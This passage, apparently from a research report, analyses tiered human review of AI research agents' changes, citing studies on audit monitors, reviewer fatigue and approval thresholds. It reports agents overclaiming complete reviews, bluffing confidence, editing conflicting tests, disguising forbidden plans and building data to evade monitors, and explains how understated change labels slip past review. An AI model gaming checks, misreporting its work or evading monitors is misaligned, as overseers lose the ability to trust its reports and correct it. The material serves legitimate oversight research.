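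In another case, an auditor flagged 68.7% of correct scientific programs as faulty, partly because the instructions made one step of a problem look like an incomplete solution to the whole. After seeing this result, the team registered a plan for a second test with reworded instructions. The share of correct programs flagged fell to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Dong reports both tests, as the stop tier would require. The second test used the same programs as the first, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new ones.

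The records have limits. The team registered one analysis a day after calculating its result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. Dong withdrew the document and labels the analysis unregistered. No person rated or judged any of the material. Dong plans to release the project's files with a later version of the paper, and until then outsiders can't check the dates of the amendments.

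Automated checks missed at least one serious error. In one study, an auditor read the wrong program 384 times. The checks confirmed that every experimental condition used the same program, but it was the wrong one in all of them. The agent found the mistake while reading a rating sheet. A team that keeps a change in the log-only tier because the outputs match could miss the same kind of error.

### A pilot that became a result

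Fujimura's late amendment, described earlier, added the pilot to the count and canceled the last of the five runs that the registration had planned after it. Fujimura set up the frozen files again, compared them, and confirmed that the pilot had used the same instructions, models and settings.

That comparison shows that the pilot tested the same system, but the pilot was already known to have succeeded, and it replaced a run whose outcome nobody could know. If each run has an 80% chance of succeeding, then with three successes already recorded, the original plan had a 64% chance of a perfect record because it needed two more successes. The amended plan needed only one more, so its chance was 80%.

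The amendment changes which data count after results are visible, so the scheme calls for a stop. The simplest response would have been to withdraw the amendment and make the last run. The four later runs each took about 7 to 18 hours to produce a draft, with about $2 in fees for an outside critique. Fujimura instead kept the amendment and reported it as a deviation that added the pilot's known result and ended the series early, so a cautious reader can ignore the pilot.

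Fujimura made a similar choice when two AI models reviewed the finished papers. One model first read them as plain text files. After seeing those reviews, Fujimura made reviews of the PDFs the main result, since the PDFs were the published form. The paper puts the earlier reviews in an appendix and gives the order of events. This is a reasonable way to handle a late change to a secondary measure because readers can compare the two sets of reviews.

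The most serious problem in Fujimura's series was a step of the plan that the agent left out without proposing a change. In the last run, the agent studied whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns. Its plan included a rule for when to qualify its claim, based on control tests with shuffled data. The shuffled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the agent's draft presented the improvement without applying the rule. An AI reviewer with access to the records noticed, and the agent rewrote the conclusion to say that the study had not established an improvement. A tier scheme would have had no proposed change to sort, so finding the omission required comparing the draft with the plan.

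## Sorting errors and the use of reviewers' time

A person or program that sorts changes into tiers can place a change too low (under-classification) or too high. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from people who compared papers with their registrations and from programs that audit research agents' records.

### How well people agree on what is minor

*Discrepancy review* (2022) tested a checking service for scientific journals. Five reviewers compared 21 submitted papers, most of them about nicotine and tobacco, with the studies' registered plans. Two reviewers worked on each paper independently. Under the original procedure, a reviewer filled in the same survey for the registration and the paper, then compared the two on 18 dimensions, including the hypotheses, outcomes, sample size, eligibility rules, data exclusion, randomization and statistical analysis. For each dimension,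 the reviewer noted any discrepancy, whether the paper disclosed it, and whether it was negligible, minor or major.

Those three grades are much like tiers, and agreement on them was low, partly because reviewers used the labels differently. When neither document mentioned an item, some reviewers called the gap negligible and others called it minor.

The reviewers also rated fixing each paper's discrepancies, overall, as quite, somewhat or not important. For the submitted papers, two reviewers' ratings matched in five cases, were one step apart in seven and were at opposite ends of the scale in one. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.05. For the published versions, the ratings matched in four cases out of seven, but two of the others were at opposite ends, and kappa was −0.21. These samples are tiny, so the true agreement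 could be much better, but they give no reason to rely on one person's judgement of what is important.

The reviewers agreed more on factual questions. For every submitted paper, they agreed on whether the registration itself had a problem, such as a plan posted on a page that its authors could still edit. For 18 of the 21, they agreed on whether the paper reported a side analysis of a larger trial (kappa 0.67). Their written reports were also fairly consistent about substantial discrepancies and differed mostly over small ones. A sorter will therefore probably do better with "does this edit change which data count?" than with "is this edit important?" Most of the five questions in the tier scheme are factual, but "could the change favor the hypothesis?" is not.

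The reviewers usually settled their disagreements easily, because one had often noticed something the other had missed. The reviewer who considered the discrepancy more important generally persuaded the other. So when two sorters disagree about a tier, the higher tier is the safer default.

The detailed checklist took a median of 105 minutes for papers with a clinical trial registration and 210 minutes for those registered on the Open Science Framework, a repository many psychologists use. The team replaced it with eight guiding questions and told reviewers not to look for minor discrepancies in the study groups or analyses. The medians fell to 28 and 50 minutes, though practice may explain some of the drop. Most of the discrepancies that reviewers had graded as major concerned hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analyses, so reviewers using a short list aimed at those parts may not miss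 much.

### What an automated audit catches

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the records of research agents for "research integrity violations". It defines 14 types, from invented citations to tampering with the program that scores the work. The type closest to a material change is the "outcome-dependent design change", in which an agent sees results and then alters the method, data or hypotheses to favor the outcome. Such a change is still a departure from the original plan even if it is disclosed.

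One AI agent, the Analyzer, reads the record of a run in segments, answers 22 questions about each segment and flags suspected violations. A second agent, the Verifier, runs on a different company's model. It checks every suspected violation against the record, then reads the whole record to look for anything the Analyzer missed.

To test this, 17 AI researchers marked the violations in 60 runs that averaged almost 800 steps. RIDAR found 83.3% of the violations they marked (its recall), and 87.1% of its findings matched one of theirs (its precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.2%. The F1 score fell by 12.7 points when a match also required the same type of violation.

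Some of that drop came from findings that merged two problems. In one run, a model that had seen the correct answers wrote the descriptions given to the tested systems, but the agent still called the evaluation objective in its report. The researchers marked two violations, but RIDAR reported one finding with a single type. Agents can similarly bundle changes, for example by putting a speed-up and a new exclusion rule in one edit. A sorter should split such an edit or give all of it the highest tier any part needs.

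The 83% is probably optimistic for sorting changes as they arrive. The Analyzer's pass through the segments reached only 38.9% recall, and the Verifier's search for omissions supplied the rest. RIDAR also had the complete record of each run, which nobody has while a change is waiting for sign-off. Siow and colleagues built a single-agent live version that sends corrections to the research agent as it works. It reduced the average number of violations left at the end of a run from 14.9 to 9.4. But in 8 of 60 comparisons, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one, and the live monitor had missed 85% of the violations left in those runs.

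RIDAR's Analyzer may not clear a concern because it is minor, because the research agent disclosed it, or because the Analyzer expects the Verifier to reject it. Its instructions leave exemptions to the Verifier. This is sensible, since an agent that both looks for problems and excuses them can drop a finding without anyone knowing it existed. The Verifier can clear a concern if, for example, the research agent later corrected the error, or recognized the problem and stopped. But its instructions don't let it clear one for being minor either, so no part of RIDAR decides that a real violation is too small to matter.

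RIDAR classifies violations by kind, not by tier. A wrong year in a citation and an invented result each count as one finding. When Siow and colleagues ran it on 300 other runs, it reported 3,964 violations, an average of 13 per run, with at least one in 299 of the runs. That total doesn't show how many could have changed a reader's conclusion. If a person spent 20 minutes grading each finding, an average run would take more than four hours.

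One of the 3,964 shows how a material change can look routine. An agent was combining several image-recognition models and checked its selection by repeating it on 40 resamples of the data. It later added another model but didn't repeat the check, and it reported the final selection as validated. A log entry reading "added a model" would have been accurate, but a reviewer couldn't have learned from it that the earlier check no longer applied.

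### Whether models can judge what a project needs

Some changes are material because they stop an experiment from answering its question, and noticing this takes scientific judgment. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in models, using 248 decisions from 26 projects. Over about six months, senior researchers had supervised AI agents on these projects and repeatedly overruled their plans. For each decision, a model received the project's files from just before the correction and chose between the agent's plan and the human-corrected plan, without knowing which was which.

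In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three sets of coding problems, and the agent proposed retesting with a larger model. According to a note in the project files, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. The senior researcher kept the small model, and a later audit found that the scorer had skipped the step that extracts an answer from the model's text, a fault that would also have affected the larger model's results.

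The table shows how often each model chose the human-corrected plan. Guessing would give 50%.

| | With the project files | With only the two plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | not tested |

Sun and colleagues kept almost only cases on which the models' answers had varied, which removed the easy ones, so these are not general error rates. This selection also makes the comparison with people somewhat unfair, because nobody chose the cases for being hard for people. The people compared were 13 doctoral students and postdocs, who could also use an AI assistant. Even so, they disagreed with the senior researcher about one time in four, so a team should expect some sorting errors from competent people too.

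GPT-6 Astra did best, at 72%, on cases where the agent had overlooked a suspicious result. It scored only 55% where the agent had drifted from the research question, for instance by testing a different claim. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an automated sorter will be better at flagging suspicious results than at detecting changes that replace the research question.

Every model did worse with the project files than without them, although for GPT-6 Astra the difference could be chance. The files include the agents' own explanations, some of which are wrong, and Claude Opus 5 accepted the mistaken note about the scorer. Long inputs can also lower accuracy for other reasons. A cautious team could have its sorter compare the edit with the locked specification before reading the agent's reasons, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

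Asking a model to reconsider its answer was a weak safeguard. Across the five models, a first reconsideration corrected 422 wrong answers but made 302 right ones wrong. A second corrected 264 and made 305 wrong.

### A week of 400 changes

Suppose research agents propose 400 changes in a week, and 20 of them are material. Suppose also that a program catches 83% of the material changes (RIDAR's recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 380. The 10% is a guess, because RIDAR's precision doesn't show what share of immaterial changes it would flag.

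On average, the program flags about 17 material changes and 38 others each week, so a person reviews about 55. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 18 hours, compared with 133 hours for all 400 changes. About three material changes go through unreviewed each week. If the misses are independent, only about 2% of weeks would have none.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| | Changes a person reviews | Hours | Material changes missed |
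|---|---|---|---|
| Original week | 55 | 18 | 3.4 |
| Program catches 60% | 50 | 17 | 8.0 |
| Program catches 95% | 57 | 19 | 1.0 |
| Program wrongly flags 1% | 20 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Program wrongly flags 30% | 131 | 44 | 3.4 |
| Only 4 of the 400 are material | 43 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 80 of the 400 are material | 98 | 33 | 13.6 |
| Each review takes 5 minutes | 55 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Ten times as many changes | 546 | 182 | 34 |

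The catch rate determines how many material changes the program misses, while the false-flag rate determines most of the reviewers' workload. Reviewers see every false alarm but none of the missed changes, so a team that tunes its program in response to complaints will tend to make it miss more. The team can learn about the misses only by checking some of the changes that the program put in the low tier, which a later section covers.

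When material changes are rarer, a larger share of the flagged changes are harmless, even if the program is just as accurate. In the original week, about 30% of the flagged changes are material. If only 4 of the 400 changes are material, that share falls to about 8%, and the reviewer approves about a dozen harmless changes for each material one.

Reviewing only the flagged changes can catch more material changes than reviewing everything. One person with 40 hours would have six minutes for each of the 400 changes. If a reviewer that hurried recognizes half of the 20 material changes, they catch 10. If the same person instead spends 20 minutes on each of the 55 flagged changes and recognizes 90% of the material ones among them, they catch about 15, in less than half the time. These recognition rates are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*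 (Jarmak, 2026) cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on covert misbehavior by AI agents, in which sending people selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-flag rate of 1%.

### Which changes to review first

Reviewers have limited time, so flagged changes still need to be ranked. The best way to rank them is by the expected harm a review would prevent per minute of reviewing. A team can estimate the expected harm by multiplying the chance that the change is wrong by the damage it would do if it were. In this invented queue, 100 points of damage means overturning the main finding, and the reviewer spots every mistake.

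| Change | Chance it is wrong | Damage | Minutes | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to the answer parser | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| New rule for excluding runs | 12% | 100 | 15 | 0.8 |
| New wording for half the prompts | 20% | 50 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Rewritten training code | 20% | 100 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Rewritten plotting code | 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |

The training code has the largest expected harm, 20 points, but reviewing it would take an hour. The top three changes take 45 minutes to review and have a combined expected harm of 32 points. Ranking only by the chance of a mistake would put the plotting code first.

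The ranking sets the order of review, but it shouldn't determine whether a held change goes ahead, so the training code stays on hold until somebody has read it. The agent can move a change up the list by making it easier to check. If the agent runs the old and new training code side by side on pilot data and attaches the comparison, the review might take 15 minutes, and the change would move to the top.

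Nobody will know these probabilities precisely. Jarmak lists factors that a system can use in their place when deciding what to send to a person, including the likely consequence, whether anyone can reverse the action, how novel it is, whether the automated monitors disagree and how good the evidence is. He advises against combining them into one unexplained risk score. That seems right, because a reviewer who sees only "risk: 0.7" has to either repeat the investigation or trust the number.

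### Approving by habit

The arithmetic assumes that a reviewer reads the fifty-fifth change as carefully as the first. Evidence from programmers who supervise AI agents suggests otherwise. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

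More approvals don't prove that reviewers missed more faults, because reviewers might have learned which of the agents' changes are safe, or the agents might have improved. The study casts doubt on the second explanation, since approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and the typical size of the changes didn't shrink.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code is inside that file. In an experiment, a request to "update the configuration"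 is just as uninformative.

Someone may still be watching when approval is automatic. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced approving each step with watching the work and stepping in, which is close to what the notify tier requires.

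A long record of approvals is also a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the wish to keep working, so a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to decide alone in future. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal should therefore rule out the result as well as the specific edit, because an agent told only "Don't drop these runs" could still apply a filter that has the same effect.

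All of this concerns programming and computer use. The problem could be worse in supervising experiments, because bad code often breaks something visible, while a badly chosen exclusion rule may produce a normal-looking result. The reviewer would then have little sign that a careless approval was a mistake.

Interfaces can make people think before they approve. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 participants in which Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as having people answer before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance, while explanations did not. Participants liked the most effective measures least. Since such measures also take time, a team might use them only for held changes, for example by asking the reviewer to pick a tier before seeing the program's choice.

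Sending fewer requests helps too. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), an agent followed the instructions of 53 add-ons while a program stopped actions that needed approval. The program stopped 170 actions, of which 145 were ordinary commands. Allowing that class of action would have cut interruptions from 3.2 per add-on to 0.5. A team that counts its requests by type can look for a similar class in its own experiments.

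### Limits on each reviewer's load

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend limiting each reviewer's load to what one person can sustain, with a limit for each level of risk and period of time. They would track how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they override the system or catch planted errors. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers.

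Suppose the reviewer in the invented week has 10 hours for this work. That is enough time to review 30 changes at 20 minutes each, but the program sends 55. The queue grows by 25 a week and reaches 100 after four weeks. The team could add a second reviewer, or slow the agents to about 220 changes a week, which would reduce the flagged changes to 30.

It would be easier to make the program flag fewer changes. Suppose a stricter setting catches 50% of the material changes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only 29 changes reach the reviewer, so the reviewer can keep up, but ten material changes a week go through unreviewed instead of three. The dashboard would look better despite the extra misses, so anyone who changes the setting should report the expected number of misses along with the new workload. Jarmak similarly wants teams to convert error rates into an expected number of cases, since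 a false-flag rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions.

Jarmak cites a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from trusting the computer more severe, though not more frequent. It is unknown whether this applies to reviewing experiments, but it is still a reason to track the time spent on each change, because a queue can stay short when the reviewer has stopped reading the changes.

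Better requests can save time without that risk. In Jarmak's system, a request for a decision includes the outcome at stake, a question answerable in one line, the options with a recommendation, and the reason the software can't decide. Jarmak has not measured whether this saves attention. The recommendation could also encourage the habitual approval it is meant to prevent, so showing it last may be better.

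### How many clean approvals justify dropping a gate

After a reviewer has approved the same kind of change many times without finding a problem, the team may want to stop asking for approval. Taneja and Weber calculate how many approvals should come first. Their company makes the approval software they describe, but anyone can check the calculation.

Suppose a fraction *ε* of the agent's changes are wrong. The chance that *N* independent changes are all correct is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. The team picks the highest error rate it can tolerate and finds the smallest *N* that makes this chance 5% or less. For a 10% error rate, *N* is 29, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If the agent got 10% or more of its changes wrong, 29 clean approvals in a row would be unlikely.

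A rule that requires ten clean approvals in a row is much weaker than it sounds, because an agent that gets 25.9% of its changes wrong still has a 5% chance of passing.

Under Taneja and Weber's rule, every rejection resets the count to zero, so the total number of reviews is much larger than *N*. The table gives their figures, plus the hours calculated at 20 minutes per review.

| Tolerated error rate | Clean approvals needed in a row | Expected total approvals | Hours |
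|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | 67 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | 131 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | 322 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 1,269 |

They suggest the 10% tolerance for actions such as editing documentation and the 2% tolerance for changes to a program's core logic. For 13 of their 33 classes of action, including destructive commands, no record is good enough.

The totals assume that the agent errs at exactly the tolerated rate. A more accurate agent needs fewer approvals. If only 1% of its changes are wrong, it needs about 34 approvals on average to reach a run of 29, and about 347 to reach a run of 149.

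A worse agent will also pass if the team waits long enough. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time will reach 29 clean approvals after about 740 reviews on average. The 5% figure applies to one fixed run of 29, but the reset rule lets the agent keep trying until it gets a lucky run. A team can avoid this by fixing the batch of changes in advance, or by using a method that takes earlier rejections into account. Taneja and Weber mention such a method but prefer the reset for now, partly because an auditor can verify it by counting.

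The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent. An agent's changes often resemble one another, and reviewing 149 nearly identical reruns of crashed jobs reveals little about the next unusual change. Taneja and Weber therefore treat *N* as a minimum.

The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer catches every mistake. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a tired reviewer notices only a fifth of its mistakes. The reviewer then rejects just 2% of the changes, and the chance that the first 29 all pass is about 56%, rather than the 5% it would be if every mistake were caught. An agent can therefore escape review sooner when its reviewer approves changes out of habit. A careful reviewer creates a different problem, because nobody will correct the agent's errors once the trial period ends. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their record measures the error rate under review,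 while the team needs to know the rate without it.

Some errors get through even when the decision to drop a review gate is justified. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 unreviewed changes is 99.3%. If a team applies the test separately to 100 classes of change, it should expect to drop about five gates wrongly in the worst case, where every class is right at the limit.

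In most experiments, only routine changes will happen often enough to provide this much evidence. An agent might rerun hundreds of crashed jobs, but it will rarely replace a judge model more than once or twice in a study, so replacing one should still require human sign-off. The count should restart when the agent's underlying model changes version, since the old approvals were given to a different system. When a class of change does pass, the team can move it from hold to notify instead of straight to the log.

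## Why an agent might understate its own changes

A research agent usually describes its own changes, and it may benefit when nobody stops to review them. Its sorting errors may therefore not be accidental, unlike those in the invented week of 400 changes.

### The incentive argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent, or the process that trained it, scores higher when nobody holds up its work.
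2. The agent's description of a change affects which tier the change goes into.
3. People rarely find errors in the lowest tier.

If all three are true, an agent that under-classifies its changes will tend to outscore one that sorts them correctly.

An agent can have a large incentive to understate a change. Suppose a hold for sign-off lasts four hours and the agent has nothing else to do, so it loses eight half-hour training runs. If the team checks 2% of the changes in the log-only tier, the agent gains on average by understating a change unless the penalty for getting caught exceeds 400 runs (8 ÷ 0.02). An agent in the Anthropic study had time for at most 96 such runs, so even losing its whole budget would not outweigh the gain. The incentive is larger if a reviewer would have refused the change, because an agent that reported it accurately would lose the benefit of the change as well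 as the time.

Training that rewards finished work will favor whatever habits get work finished, and those could include describing large changes as minor. An agent could therefore understate its changes without calculating that doing so helps it finish.

### Testing the premises

Training probably rewards work that looks finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often give an agent a single score for a whole run, so every step in a high-scoring run gets some credit, even if nobody checked it. The paper cites OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

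*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a model that learned to add assurances of success to its predictions of how software would respond. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The paper also cites a test in which a fixed persuasive answer that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so a grader doesn't always reward confident wording.

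Whether a hold puts the agent at a disadvantage depends on the team. In the four-tier scheme a hold pauses only one step, and a team could also stop counting time while the agent waits. If the agent loses nothing by waiting and is heavily penalized for a bad unreviewed change, the incentive to understate changes reverses. The agent then does best by sending everything to a person, which overloads the reviewer.

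The second premise is true wherever people rely on summaries. Yang and colleagues note that developers use agents' progress updates and change summaries to decide what to review, accept or investigate. The premise is weaker in the Anthropic study, where the monitors read the code. But a sorter that reads both the code and the agent's summary can still be misled, as Claude Opus 5 was when it accepted an agent's mistaken note in the test by Sun and colleagues. Some facts don't appear in the code, such as whether the agent had looked at the results or compared outputs on pilot data. Unless the system logs these facts, only the agent can report them.

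The third premise is nearly true by design, because people review log-only changes only when they audit the log. Some errors become obvious without an audit. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent reported that its fix ensured certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

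Errors in a research paper can be much harder to notice. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers by AI agents and found numbers that came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple check that a number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

Checking can work when agents are told to do it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes main agents that were instructed to double-check the work of subagents, the agents they delegated tasks to. The paper reports five cases in which a subagent invented or misstated results, all of which the main agent caught before the final draft.

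### Three causes that look alike

Suppose an agent switches to faster attention code that corrupts the model it is training, and logs the change as a routine speed-up. It could write the same entry for any of three reasons. It may not know about the corruption, which would be an honest error. It may have learned in training that brief, reassuring entries score well, and write one without intending to mislead. Or it may expect a reviewer to object and word the entry to prevent that, which is deliberate concealment.

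The right remedy depends on why an agent understates its changes. Clearer rules can reduce honest errors, but they won't do much about a habit that training keeps rewarding. An agent that is hiding something can also use those rules to learn which descriptions avoid review.

A large sample of an agent's changes can hint at why it understates them. An agent that is confused about the rules should sometimes ask for sign-off on trivial changes, whereas a trained habit or concealment would push errors toward the lower tiers. This pattern is only a rough guide, since an agent that overlooks a consequence will also rate the change too low. The agent's written reasoning can reveal concealment but can't rule it out, because models don't always write down what drives their behavior.

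Much of the misreporting in agents' papers looks more like bad bookkeeping than fraud. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check, though that rate is uncertain because a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the underlying work, and the criteria for overt cheating, such as leaked test data, almost never applied. When the researchers labeled 256 numerical claims by hand, they found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else.

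An agent can report a real number in the wrong place because it looks better there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize a case study by Owen in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the out-of-scope selection. Under the tier scheme, choosing among finished runs this way would be a stop, because it changes which data count after the agent has seen the results.

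Other agents knew they were breaking a rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines coding agents whose tests conflicted with the written specification. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes, both judges found that the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning. In about a third of the episodes, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. These figures cover only agents that cheated, so they don't show how common cheating is.

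An agent can know about a problem without hiding it, and what the cheating agents told the user varied widely by model. One agent had a test that wrongly expected three words in "hello world". It edited the test file, reasoning that a human auditor would understand why, but it submitted no report, so a user would have had to find the edit. Mentioning an auditor in the prompt changed some agents' reasoning more than their actions.

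### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses game theory to study a similar temptation. An AI agent privately learns whether a task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, then reports high or low confidence to the user. The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50 to her, or pay the agent 0.10 to try, which it keeps even if it fails. Success is worth 1 to her, so delegating is better for her only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

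Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how often its tasks will be easy, but she updates her beliefs as she learns more. She has to delegate a task to find out whether the agent will succeed at it.

If strategic agents also reported honestly, a report of high confidence would always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, which requires that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the second round, strategic agents have no future fees to protect anyway.

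A user who expects bluffing may still delegate. Suppose she thinks that half of all tasks are easy, half of all agents are honest, and the other half are strategic and always claim high confidence. Then she expects three-quarters of reports to claim high confidence and two-thirds of those to be true. She expects tasks with such reports to succeed about 62% of the time, which is just enough for her to delegate.

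Reputation restrains the agent only if it would lose the user's trust by failing. Even then, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task if the current round makes up more than about 46% of its total payoff. If the round makes up less, the agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, and it does so more often when the user trusts it more, because the user is then more willing to blame a failure on bad luck.

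The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, play the agent about 4,000 times and told it the true chance of success each time. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. The model bluffed about 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff. It underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

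In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Without the game, its average confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy. With the game's incentives, the gap was 19 points, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

The prompt told the model that it was strategic and should maximize its payoff, so the 56% measures how one model behaves under those instructions. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would mislead someone without them.

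Arghal and colleagues also calculate that a user who believed the agent's bluffs would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegating. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were bluffs. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that agents understate their changes can distrust every "minor" label but still won't know which ones are wrong.

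Reputation is a much weaker check on tier labels than on bluffing in the game. A user who delegates in the game sees the outcome, so a bluff on a hard task fails in front of her 85% of the time. A false "minor" label instead keeps people from looking. If a team checks 2% of its log-only changes, those checks have at most a 2% chance of catching a false label. When one failure would end the user's trust, the agent in the game weighs its current fee against an 85% chance of losing the next one. If that chance were 2%, the agent would have to value the next fee about fifty times as much as the current one before the risk deterred it.

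Unlike the user in the game, who can't inspect the agent's private estimate, a reviewer can check the agent's label by reading the code change that comes with it.

### Concealment in the Anthropic study

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating after each run. A program scanned the agents' complete records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read every flagged record in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. The categories overlap:

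- In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a luckier score.
- In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to evade the monitor.
- In eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer by disguising a plan that the rules forbade.

The last two groups come closest to deliberate under-classification, because the agent tried to make a forbidden step look acceptable. They make up 13 to 18 of the 39 cases, or about 1% of all records. None of these attempts produced a method that reached the top three on its leaderboard.

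The 2.4% is a rate of attempts. The monitor counted a clear attempt even if the system blocked it or the agent later gave up, but not if the agent only considered a shortcut and rejected it. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If it caught only half, the true rate would be about 4.9%. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not strongly trying to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might manipulate evaluations or pick its best runs.

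The study also can't show how often an agent would choose too low a tier, because its approval system had only one tier. Adding a log-only tier would give agents a reason to call changes minor.

### Overclaiming without pressure to deceive

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents describe their work accurately when nobody pushes them to lie. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A file counted as touched if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

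In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The table shows what it wrote in those runs.

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two rows count misleading reviews, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. More capable models were no more candid about gaps in their reviews than weaker ones. Agents that were required to use subagents covered more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

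The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file.

These rates come from jobs that the researchers deliberately made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The same problem occurs in real work, though perhaps less often. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). RIDAR's audits also found that misreporting was common in research runs.

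A tier scheme depends on similar statements, although none of this evidence measures how agents classify changes. In the scheme described earlier, a rewrite can drop to the log-only tier if the old and new code give the same outputs on pilot data. An agent that compared five runs but reported fifty would get the rewrite into that tier on false evidence, and the code change would look the same as if it had compared all fifty.

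Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which requires an intent to deceive. Graders may prefer an agent's claim that the work is complete to an admission that something is missing, in which case training would teach the agent to make that claim. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only on longer or duller jobs. The researchers didn't test either explanation. OpenAI had already tried to fix o3's false claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

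### Errors that survive review

Training against human review can make the remaining errors harder to find. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published in May, argues this about agents that research AI safety. It assumes that the agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals. Developers train agents partly on human approval, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some tasks, so training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

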